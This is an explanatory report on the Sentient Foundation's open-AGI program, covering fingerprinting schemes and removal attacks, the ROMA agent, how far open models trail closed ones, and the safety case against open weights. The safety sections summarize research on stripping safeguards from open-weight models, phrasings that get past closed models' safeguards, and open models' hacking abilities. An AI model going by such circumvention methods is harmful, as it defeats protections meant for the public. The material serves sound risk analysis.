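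A watermark is a slight preference for certain words, spread over a whole answer. It is too weak for a reader to notice, but someone who knows the secret can detect it statistically. The scheme in the test applied its watermark only to answers on particular subjects, such as medicine. It avoids a weakness of most of the other schemes, which need the model to repeat an exact memorized answer. Nasery and colleagues call this approach a promising direction.

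*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports even better results for a scheme of this type. On three models with one to eight billion weights, every fingerprint survived further training on French conversations and attempts to disguise the answers by rewording them. The two older schemes in the comparison lost most or all of their fingerprints after the same training. However, designers choose which attacks to test their schemes on, and several schemes that later failed had also done well in their designers' tests.

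The tests by Nasery and colleagues also have limits. The largest models they tested had about eight billion weights, far fewer than the best open models. They tested ordinary chatbots, not models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Fingerprints might behave differently in those models, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be much safer there.

### Distilled copies and the Fingerprinting Leaderboard

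A rival can also copy a model without its weights through distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model on them. An ordinary fingerprint usually won't carry over, because the rival is unlikely to ask the secret questions. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a way to choose the original model's words so that a statistical trace shows up in any model trained on its answers. Earlier methods could do this only by making the original model's answers noticeably worse.

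On October 20, 2026, Sentient (2026) announced that the Foundation was launching the Fingerprinting Leaderboard, a public benchmark for comparing schemes. It is supposed to measure whether a scheme works, how much it harms the model and "ultimately" whether the fingerprints survive attempts to remove them. That wording may mean the removal tests will come later. Those tests are the most important part, since most existing schemes already work well when no one attacks them.

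Sentient acknowledges in the announcement that its researchers had evaded its own method. It deserves credit for this, since a company that sells a security product has a reason to keep such results quiet. However, it writes that the tests took place "recently", although the paper appeared in September 2025, more than a year earlier.

Sentient also calls the leaderboard the first open benchmark of its kind, which is doubtful. *SoK* (2025) had already introduced LeaFBench, a fingerprinting benchmark with public code, in August 2025. LeaFBench contains 149 models and covers 13 kinds of changes that people make to a model after its release, including further training and compression. The leaderboard could still be new in a narrower sense if it keeps accepting new schemes and attacks.

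The Foundation will rank its own method against its competitors'. It could make the results more credible by letting outside researchers submit the attacks and publishing all the code.

Constantin (2026) reported in November that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had released FlashProve, an open-source tool that can prove which AI model answered a user (*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). Customers could use such a proof to check that they are getting the model they paid for. But a host secretly running a stolen model would have no reason to supply one, so the tool probably can't replace fingerprints.

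### What this means for paying open developers

Fingerprints seem useful for settling who made a model when nobody has tried hard to hide its origin. In 2024, for example, a team released a model called Llama3-V without crediting the model it came from, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Nasery and colleagues, the team withdrew Llama3-V after people compared how the two models responded to unusual questions. Such evidence could be quite useful to developers who mainly want credit for their work.

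Fingerprints are a much weaker basis for collecting money. If a host would save $50,000 in fees by not reporting its use but lose a $200,000 deposit if caught, cheating pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 25%. The host is almost certain to lose the deposit when half of the fingerprints survive, but one test catches it only 11.5% of the time when 6% survive. The expected loss is then $23,000, less than half of what the host saves.

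The maker could test again with new fingerprints. After three tests, the chance of catching the host would be about 31%, and cheating would no longer be profitable. But three tests would use 60 fingerprints and roughly triple the risk of falsely accusing an honest host. If the host has suppressed every fingerprint, as happened with Sentient's method, more tests don't help.

Even perfect fingerprints would leave large gaps. An inspector can query a public chatbot but not a model that a bank runs for its own staff. Deposits work only on hosts who have agreed to pay them. Someone who gets leaked weights has no deposit to lose, so the maker would have to sue, as software companies already do.

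The license also creates a problem for developers who want to call their work open source. OML 1.0 requires hosts to request permission for every question, which an open-source license never does. A developer who offers the same copy under both sets of terms can't expect people to choose the one that costs money.

Sentient already has a simpler way to pay developers. According to the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, they earn SENT when their models or agents answer requests on the GRID. Those requests pass through the network, so it can count them without anyone checking for fingerprints. This is much closer to how closed AI companies charge for their models. The developer earns money from the hosted service, and the open weights serve partly as advertising.

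### How ROMA divides up a task

ROMA, short for Recursive Open Meta-Agent, is free software for building agents. An agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes steps, such as searching the web or running code, to finish a task. Agents struggle with long tasks because they must keep track of everything they have found, and an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. ROMA is designed to avoid these problems by breaking a large task into smaller ones and giving each part of the job to one of four components.

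If a user asks ROMA to compare how Germany, Japan and Canada pay for nursing homes, the *atomizer* first checks whether the task is simple enough to do in one go. It isn't, so the *planner* splits it into one task for each country and another for the comparison. Each task goes back to the atomizer, which might classify Germany as simple enough but Canada as needing another split because its provinces have different rules. An *executor* carries out each simple task, for example by searching the web. The *aggregator* then combines the results, first for Canada's provinces and then for the whole question.

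ROMA is called "recursive" because it treats every smaller task in the same way as the original one. Each executor receives a short, clear assignment instead of the whole history of the project. Users can also use the tree of tasks to find where a wrong answer came from, which is much harder with an agent that works through one long list of steps.

The number of tasks can grow quickly, though. *ROMA* (2026) reports a limit of 12 smaller tasks per split in its experiments. If every task split to the limit, two rounds would produce 144 tasks and three rounds 1,728, and the user would pay for the computing. Errors also add up. If an answer depends on ten smaller results and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. The aggregator may detect some mistakes, especially if two results contradict each other.

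In those experiments, the atomizer could produce up to 8,000 tokens, the planner 32,000 and the aggregator 180,000. The aggregator needs the most room because it has to write up the other components' findings.

The paper's setup was also only partly open. The main components ran on GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from Zhipu, but the web search used GPT-5 mini, a closed model from OpenAI. ROMA is no less open for this, since its users can choose other models, but the setup shows how an open-source agent can depend on a company that could raise its prices or withdraw its model.

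### ROMA's test scores

In 2025, Sentient reported that ROMA had answered 45.6% of questions correctly on SEAL-0, against 36% for Kimi Researcher, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 19.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. SEAL-0 is part of SealQA, a benchmark of questions for which a web search turns up conflicting or misleading pages. Its creators picked the SEAL-0 questions because leading chatbots at the time got almost all of them wrong.

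SEAL-0 has only 111 questions, so ROMA's lead over Kimi Researcher came to about 11 questions. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, and the lead could be partly luck. The gap with Gemini is too large for luck to explain, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ROMA's design. Measuring that would require running the same model and search tool with and without ROMA.

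In November 2025, Moonshot AI reported a SEAL-0 score of 56.3% for its new open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which was higher than ROMA's. AI models have improved greatly since then, so ROMA's old score is of little use to anyone choosing an agent today. But ROMA can run on newer models, and testing it with one would be far more informative.

Sentient also reported 81.7% for ROMA's search agent on FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o Search scored 65.6%, and Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, scored 44.4%. According to Sentient, ROMA was also the top trending project for two weeks on GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source code. That ranking measures attention rather than how many people kept using ROMA.

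### Open Deep Search, EvoSkills and Arena

Open Deep Search, an earlier project from 2025, is a free alternative to AI search services such as Perplexity's. Its search tool rewords the user's question in several ways, looks up each version and picks out the most relevant passages from the pages it finds. An agent then reads the passages and decides whether to answer, search again or run a calculation. Users can choose any language model to run it.

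Open Deep Search, using DeepSeek's R1, scored 75.3% on FRAMES, almost ten points above GPT-4o Search. This result supports the Foundation's case for funding open tools better than ROMA's lead on SEAL-0 does. A small team combined its own free software with an open-weight model that DeepSeek had paid to train, and for a while it beat a commercial product from one of the richest AI companies.

EvoSkills is meant to help agents improve with practice. It creates and refines "skills", written instructions that an agent can reuse for similar tasks. This is cheaper than retraining the underlying model, and people can read the instructions to see what the agent has learned.

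Arena is a testing service for agents. In the launch announcement, which the crypto exchange MEXC posted on its website, Sentient describes it as a live environment where thousands of developers test competing approaches to difficult business problems. The first task was to draw correct conclusions from long, disorganized documents such as investment proposals, according to Bloomingbit's *Sentient officially launches 'Arena,' an AI verification platform*.

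Tyagi expects Arena to become a recognized certification standard, but it would first need users with no stake in Sentient. The first participants were Founders Fund, Pantera and Franklin Templeton. Sentient presented them as a sign of early interest from institutions, but Founders Fund and Pantera led its seed round, and Franklin Templeton is reportedly also an investor.

The launch provides better evidence of Franklin Templeton's involvement than the June announcement of the $42 million program. Julian Love, who works on digital assets at the firm, is quoted by name on why companies need to know whether agents are reliable in real work. But Love is talking about Arena and doesn't say what the firm is contributing to the grants.

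## The argument that AGI should be open

The Foundation makes its case for open AGI mainly through short statements by Sachi Kamiya. Besides comparing AI companies to OPEC, Kamiya says in *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* that open models are improving astonishingly fast and are bound to catch up with the best closed ones. When that happens, Kamiya wants the people who build on open models to profit from them and not pay rent for intelligence forever. Together with the Foundation's launch release from February, these statements add up to roughly this argument:

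1. A few companies control the strongest AI.
2. Their control is harmful, because they can meter AI, set its price and decide who gets it.
3. Open models can match closed ones.
4. Lack of money is what holds open developers back.
5. Releasing models openly spreads power to more people.

If all of this is true, paying for open development is a good way to keep power over AI from concentrating in a few hands. The program depends most on the claims about performance and money, because grants would achieve little if open models couldn't compete or if their developers needed something money can't buy.

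### The comparison with OPEC

A few companies do control the best models. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, all of them closed. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 152.

Cheng and colleagues went further in their 2024 paper on OML, writing that a few organizations almost entirely control AI's development and deployment. That claim is harder to defend now that anyone can download a model only seven points below the leading one.

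The comparison with OPEC has other problems. OPEC's members can raise the price of oil by agreeing to pump less, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta compete for the same customers, and the Foundation offers no evidence that they coordinate. Oil producers also own deposits that nobody else can create, whereas a new company with enough chips and good researchers can train a model, as Moonshot did.

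Kamiya's claim that these companies decide who gets AI is better supported. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of two US House committees mention Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release. The public had no say in the decision to restrict it, whether or not that decision was wise.

The complaint about metering could also apply to Sentient's own technology. In the ideal version of OML, a model's owner would meter it, set its price and decide who may use it. Sentient could reasonably reply that thousands of small owners would compete with one another, but that would imply that the problem with closed AI is the small number of sellers and that metering itself is harmless.

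### Prices have fallen, not risen

The price of AI has fallen sharply, whereas a cartel would normally keep prices up. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's research on five benchmarks covering math, science and games of skill. The lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which is about a 13-fold drop in a year.

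In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004. Both models are closed, and OpenAI cut its own price by a factor of more than 700.

The cost of matching a new score falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter when a model has just reached it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. That short-lived premium is the closest thing in the data to the "rent" Kamiya complains about.

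These figures don't settle the question in favor of the closed companies, though. A low price for last year's abilities doesn't help someone who needs this year's best model. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the article that investors may also be paying for part of the decline by letting AI companies sell at a loss. If investors stop accepting losses, prices could rise again, and a business that had built everything on one company's model would have to pay more or start over. Competition from open models has probably pushed prices down too, although Roodman and Bye's summary doesn't estimate by how much.

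The owner of a closed model can also withdraw it or turn customers away, however cheap it is. This is probably a better reason than price to want open models.

### How far open models trail

To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, averaged over every day in the period.

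Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5.1 (149.7), which OpenAI released on November 13, 2025, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released five days later. Judged only by these scores, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

Epoch's main estimate is more lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. By that measure, open models lagged by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The average is six months if the open model's score has to be higher outright.

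The average score gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so four months is a generous figure.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to a public test, whose questions they can see, but not to a private one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed companies don't always release their best models, both of which would make the true gap larger than its estimate.

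Other researchers have measured single skills. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity in mid-2026. The model did about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar results for cybersecurity and for a test of whether models can follow photos of IKEA furniture being assembled.

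| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks, from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
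| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open models in Epoch's October comparison.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

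### Whether open models will catch up

In its February release, the Sentient Foundation wrote that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models had proven that open AI can "match or even surpass" closed AI. Open models do match or surpass some closed models, but not the best ones. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) noted in July that open models had never taken a clear lead.

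The measurements also don't support Kamiya's certainty that open models will catch up. Epoch's estimate of the gap rose from three months to four, a change that could be noise but isn't progress. AISI did find that the gap in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months for earlier models, had narrowed. Overall, open developers have kept pace with rapid progress at the frontier but haven't gained much ground.

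Distillation may be part of the reason. The House chairmen write that, according to federal investigators, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A developer that trains its models on a competitor's answers can follow closely but can't get ahead that way. The lag could grow if the American companies became better at blocking such accounts.

However, Kamiya's argument doesn't really depend on open models taking the lead. A model that sorts customers' complaints well enough will still do so when a better model comes out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A model that is a few months behind may be good enough for people who want to build such products.

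*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), gives a reason to doubt that open models are much cheaper. Closed companies also keep making each level of ability cheaper, so an open model has to compete with their current prices. If the cost of a new ability falls by 66% a quarter, it will have fallen by about 75% after four months, when the open model arrives. Tunguz found that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper to use than GPT-5.2.

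The cheapest one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less, so a customer who chooses carefully can still save a lot. Customers can also adapt an open model to their own work and keep the result, a benefit that price comparisons leave out.

### Money, computing power and staff

Small teams do lack money. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, which announced its grants for open-source AI, that people behind useful projects often couldn't afford to finish or maintain them. It considered the problem worse in AI than in other software because even adapting an existing model takes a lot of computing power.

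The leading open models come from China's main developers, which the House chairmen say can sustain heavy losses because they have state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. They still trail the American companies, so money alone evidently isn't enough to catch up.

Nearly matching a leading model does seem to take much less computation than building the leading model did. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even a large error would leave a considerable difference.

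At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation for V3, Kimi K2.5's final training run would cost about $10 million and GPT-5's about $112 million. The Foundation's $42 million could pay for a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, but not one the size of GPT-5's.

The leading companies also have advantages that are hard to buy with a grant. They can offer researchers far more than a nonprofit could, and reserve chips years ahead. Their products constantly generate data on what users ask for and where the model fails. A volunteer who gives away a software library gets bug reports, which are useful but can't train a model.

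Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, a company developing open AI, published a more hopeful view. It argues that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, concentrated AI in a few labs. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards its successes, lets many more companies take part, because they can start from an existing model and improve it on their own product. A small team with Kimi's weights and a good set of practice tasks could make substantial progress on a modest grant.

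Prime Intellect sells the tools for this, so its backers have a financial reason to think so. Its annualized revenue of over $100 million also suggests that customers will pay for some open AI without a foundation's help. Large companies are contributing too. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reported in July that the Emirati company had joined the alliance and that its chief executive called open models at the frontier "essential".

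Lack of money therefore mainly holds back small teams, while anyone trying to train a leading model is also short of computing power, data and experienced staff.

### What people can do with free weights

A free model can be expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even with each weight compressed to half a byte, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, all of which has to fit in fast memory. That takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them costs $36 an hour, or about $26,000 a month, which is affordable for a bank but not for a student.

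Most people will therefore use such a model through a company that runs it for them and pay per question, much as they would for a closed one. But any company with the hardware can offer Kimi K3, subject to its license, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can switch to another and keep the same model.

Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If this continues, the student will be at a real disadvantage but will be able to run a model as good as today's best within about a year.

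Free weights also leave the decision to publish with the developer. Alibaba, whose cloud business is on the Foundation's list of supporters, has released many Qwen models openly, but Epoch lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service. If a few companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing their best models, open developers would soon fall further behind, and a $100,000 grant would not close the gap.

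Users would at least keep the copies they already have, although these would slowly go out of date.

### American companies and Chinese models

The November 20, 2026, report by House chairmen Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, both Republicans, shows the benefits and risks of depending on someone else's weights. Their committees spent seven months examining why American companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. The chairmen concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

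Airbnb runs customized Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of the report. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb benefits from Qwen without paying Alibaba, which developed it, and this is almost exactly what Kamiya wants for people who build on open models.

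The chairmen expect that users of Chinese models will have to pay later. Some new Chinese licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen compare this to the case of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. American carriers bought Huawei's products because they were cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove them.

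The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb can keep running the weights it has without Alibaba's help, and can switch to another model without replacing radios on towers. But the chairmen point out that a company can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it difficult to trace. Replacing it can take months of work.

Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and create an American open-weight initiative. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

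The chairmen share the Foundation's wish for more open models, but they care a great deal about who makes them. If Congress followed their advice, a startup that used the Foundation's money to build on Qwen could lose access to customers who work for the federal government. The startup could reduce that risk by designing its product to make switching models easy.

### How far the comparison with Linux goes

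At the Foundation's launch, Kamiya said that open AGI should become the backbone of human progress, "just as Linux became the open backbone of the internet". Linus Torvalds began Linux in 1991 as a student in Helsinki, and thousands of programmers have since improved it, many of them as employees of companies that rely on it.

Models resemble Linux most in how easily people can copy them. Another copy costs almost nothing, the developer can't recall it, and anyone who has it can change it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also mentions easier collaboration as an advantage.

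Collaboration works differently for open models than for open-source software, though. If one programmer fixes Linux's support for a printer and another speeds up file storage, the maintainers can usually accept both changes, because they affect different lines of code. If two teams train copies of Kimi, one on medicine and the other on contract law, each changes numbers throughout the model. Averaging the two sets of weights sometimes preserves both skills and sometimes damages them. When Moonshot releases its next model, both teams have to repeat their training on the new weights.

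Open models are also harder to inspect than Linux. A programmer can read Linux's code and find the line that causes a crash, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a hidden flaw may go unnoticed even though the whole model is public. The House chairmen make the related point that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

Weights are still useful to researchers, who can use them to record what happens inside a model, change some of the numbers and see how its answers change. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on exactly the same model years later, which they can't do if a company has replaced or withdrawn a closed one.

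The largest difference is the cost of starting. A laptop can turn Linux's source code into a working program in an hour or two, so anyone who disagrees with the maintainers can make their own version. Someone who disagrees with how Moonshot trains a model needs millions of dollars to train their own from scratch. Organizations can share that cost, as the government and Nvidia have done for Ai2, but this takes large contributions from a few of them rather than small ones from thousands of volunteers.

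The Foundation's release also cites Android, Google's phone operating system, which is a less comforting precedent. Android's core is open source, and it made smartphones much cheaper. But phone makers also wanted Google's app store, which is not open. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for making phone makers preinstall its search app and browser to get the app store. An open core can spread widely and still leave one company with much control if that company owns the closed part that everyone needs.

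The comparison with Linux works best for the software around the models. Programs such as llama.cpp are ordinary code that volunteers can read, fix and combine, and a new contributor needs only a computer and some time. These programs also work with models from many developers, so users can switch models without replacing the rest of their setup.

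## The safety objection to openly released models

Developers can't take back weights they have released. This protects companies like Airbnb from losing access to a model, but it is also the basis of the main safety objection to open models. If a model turns out to be good at helping people make biological weapons or break into hospitals' computers, those people can keep it too.

A company that discovers its closed model is dangerous can change the model, tighten its filters or shut it down. Developers permanently lose these options once they release a model's weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. They can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, and anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it.

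The developer can't rely on the model's own safeguards either. A chatbot refuses harmful requests mainly because its maker trained it to, and further training can undo this. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI reported defeating the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested (University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026)). Many users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. The MIT researcher Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately trained them to lack safeguards.

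The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can close a customer's account, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Nobody screens requests to a model on a private computer. A fingerprint might show whose model it is, but only after someone has misused it.

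A developer who publishes a model's weights gives every future user all of its abilities, including the ones its safeguards had blocked. Critics conclude that nobody should release a model this way if those abilities could cause serious harm.

### Why the objection applies more to AGI than to today's tools

Once a model is openly released, nobody can recall it. The harm from a mistaken release therefore depends on what the model can do. A small model that sorts customer complaints wouldn't need to be recalled, but an AGI could do the work of an experienced virologist or a professional hacker. Anyone who downloaded it would have that expert's help, without the risk that the expert would refuse or call the police.

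Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without safeguards grows with the model's size. They argue that an open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Their view carries some weight because they work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and at Zhipu (now Z.ai), which publishes some of the best open models.

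Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and adapt, so the danger comes mainly from well-funded groups. This is only partly reassuring, since a criminal gang can afford $36 an hour to run Kimi K3, and smaller models have tended to catch up within about a year.

Alignment is a concern as well as misuse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that powerful models may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But the available evidence comes from today's models, so it can't settle the question for AGI.

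### How well open models can hack

In July 2026, the British and American testing centers, AISI and CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release. One of their tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The older open model GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

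Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. But an attacker can try more than once. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts will produce at least one success about 65% of the time. The 10% figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. The simulated network also had no defenders, and on a real network an early attempt might set off an alarm and ruin later ones.

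The open models were far behind the best closed models on the hardest work. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result an attacker can achieve, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which often completed the early stages of a long attack but failed to finish it.

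When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Anthropic argued that the free availability of GLM-5.3 created a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to make this argument, but Z.ai's own delay supports the concern.

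By early 2026, nobody had used open models to cause a widespread catastrophe. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that the weaker models people have had for years are safe, but it is very little evidence about models that are only a few months old. Open models have already contributed to serious crimes. According to Casper, people who produce sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because these run offline, where moderators have few chances to intervene.

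### How much open models help with biological weapons

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, experts acting as attackers, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. One automated test has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory work. A high score shows that a model can answer expert-level questions, but not that a beginner could use its advice. The trials come closer to measuring this. The paper calls the field methodologically immature.

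OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. Even these copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

This test is much more informative than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because it estimates what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights. But the estimate depends on the training methods used in the test. If someone invents a better method next year, the same weights could become more dangerous, and OpenAI could do nothing about it.

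By mid-2026, the leading open models were harder to defend on safety grounds. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, while Claude refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested for comparison.

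Closed models have weak safeguards too. FAR.AI found hundreds of phrasings that could get any request past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for all users at once.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If users can undo a model's training to refuse, a developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that could help with weapons.

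The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version also used a small AI model to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. This second check took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess without knowing any biology. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

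O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering remained effective, while safeguards added after initial training had failed with less than a tenth as much further training. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles also quickly weakened those safeguards but not the filtering. Honest users who adapt a filtered model to their business are therefore less likely to remove its protections by accident.

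But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $70 at $2 an hour per chip. A government or a rich criminal group could spend thousands of times as much, and the team did not test attacks on that scale.

Filtering also did little when the question came with a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could readily use it. Another safeguard helped against this, but none of the team's defenses withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a very capable model, which could explain the document, connect it with others and correct the reader's mistakes.

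It is unclear how well the method will work for larger models, which might infer the missing facts. It probably works better for biology than for hacking, because much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental results, while the skills for breaking into software overlap heavily with those for writing and fixing it.

Later work tries to make the filter more precise. Harmless documents often contain a few unwanted sentences. To avoid discarding the rest, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual words and word pieces. Another approach puts certain abilities in a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public release. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on this, but according to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown it only at small scale.

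Developers don't always filter this thoroughly. The team behind Beam, a new model, removed personal data and explicit material from its training text but left filters for individual harms to future work (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)).

### What one more release adds

Defenders of open models reply that critics should count only the marginal risk, the harm people could do with a new model minus the harm they could already do without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which experts from 30 countries helped to write, described broad agreement on this standard by early 2025.

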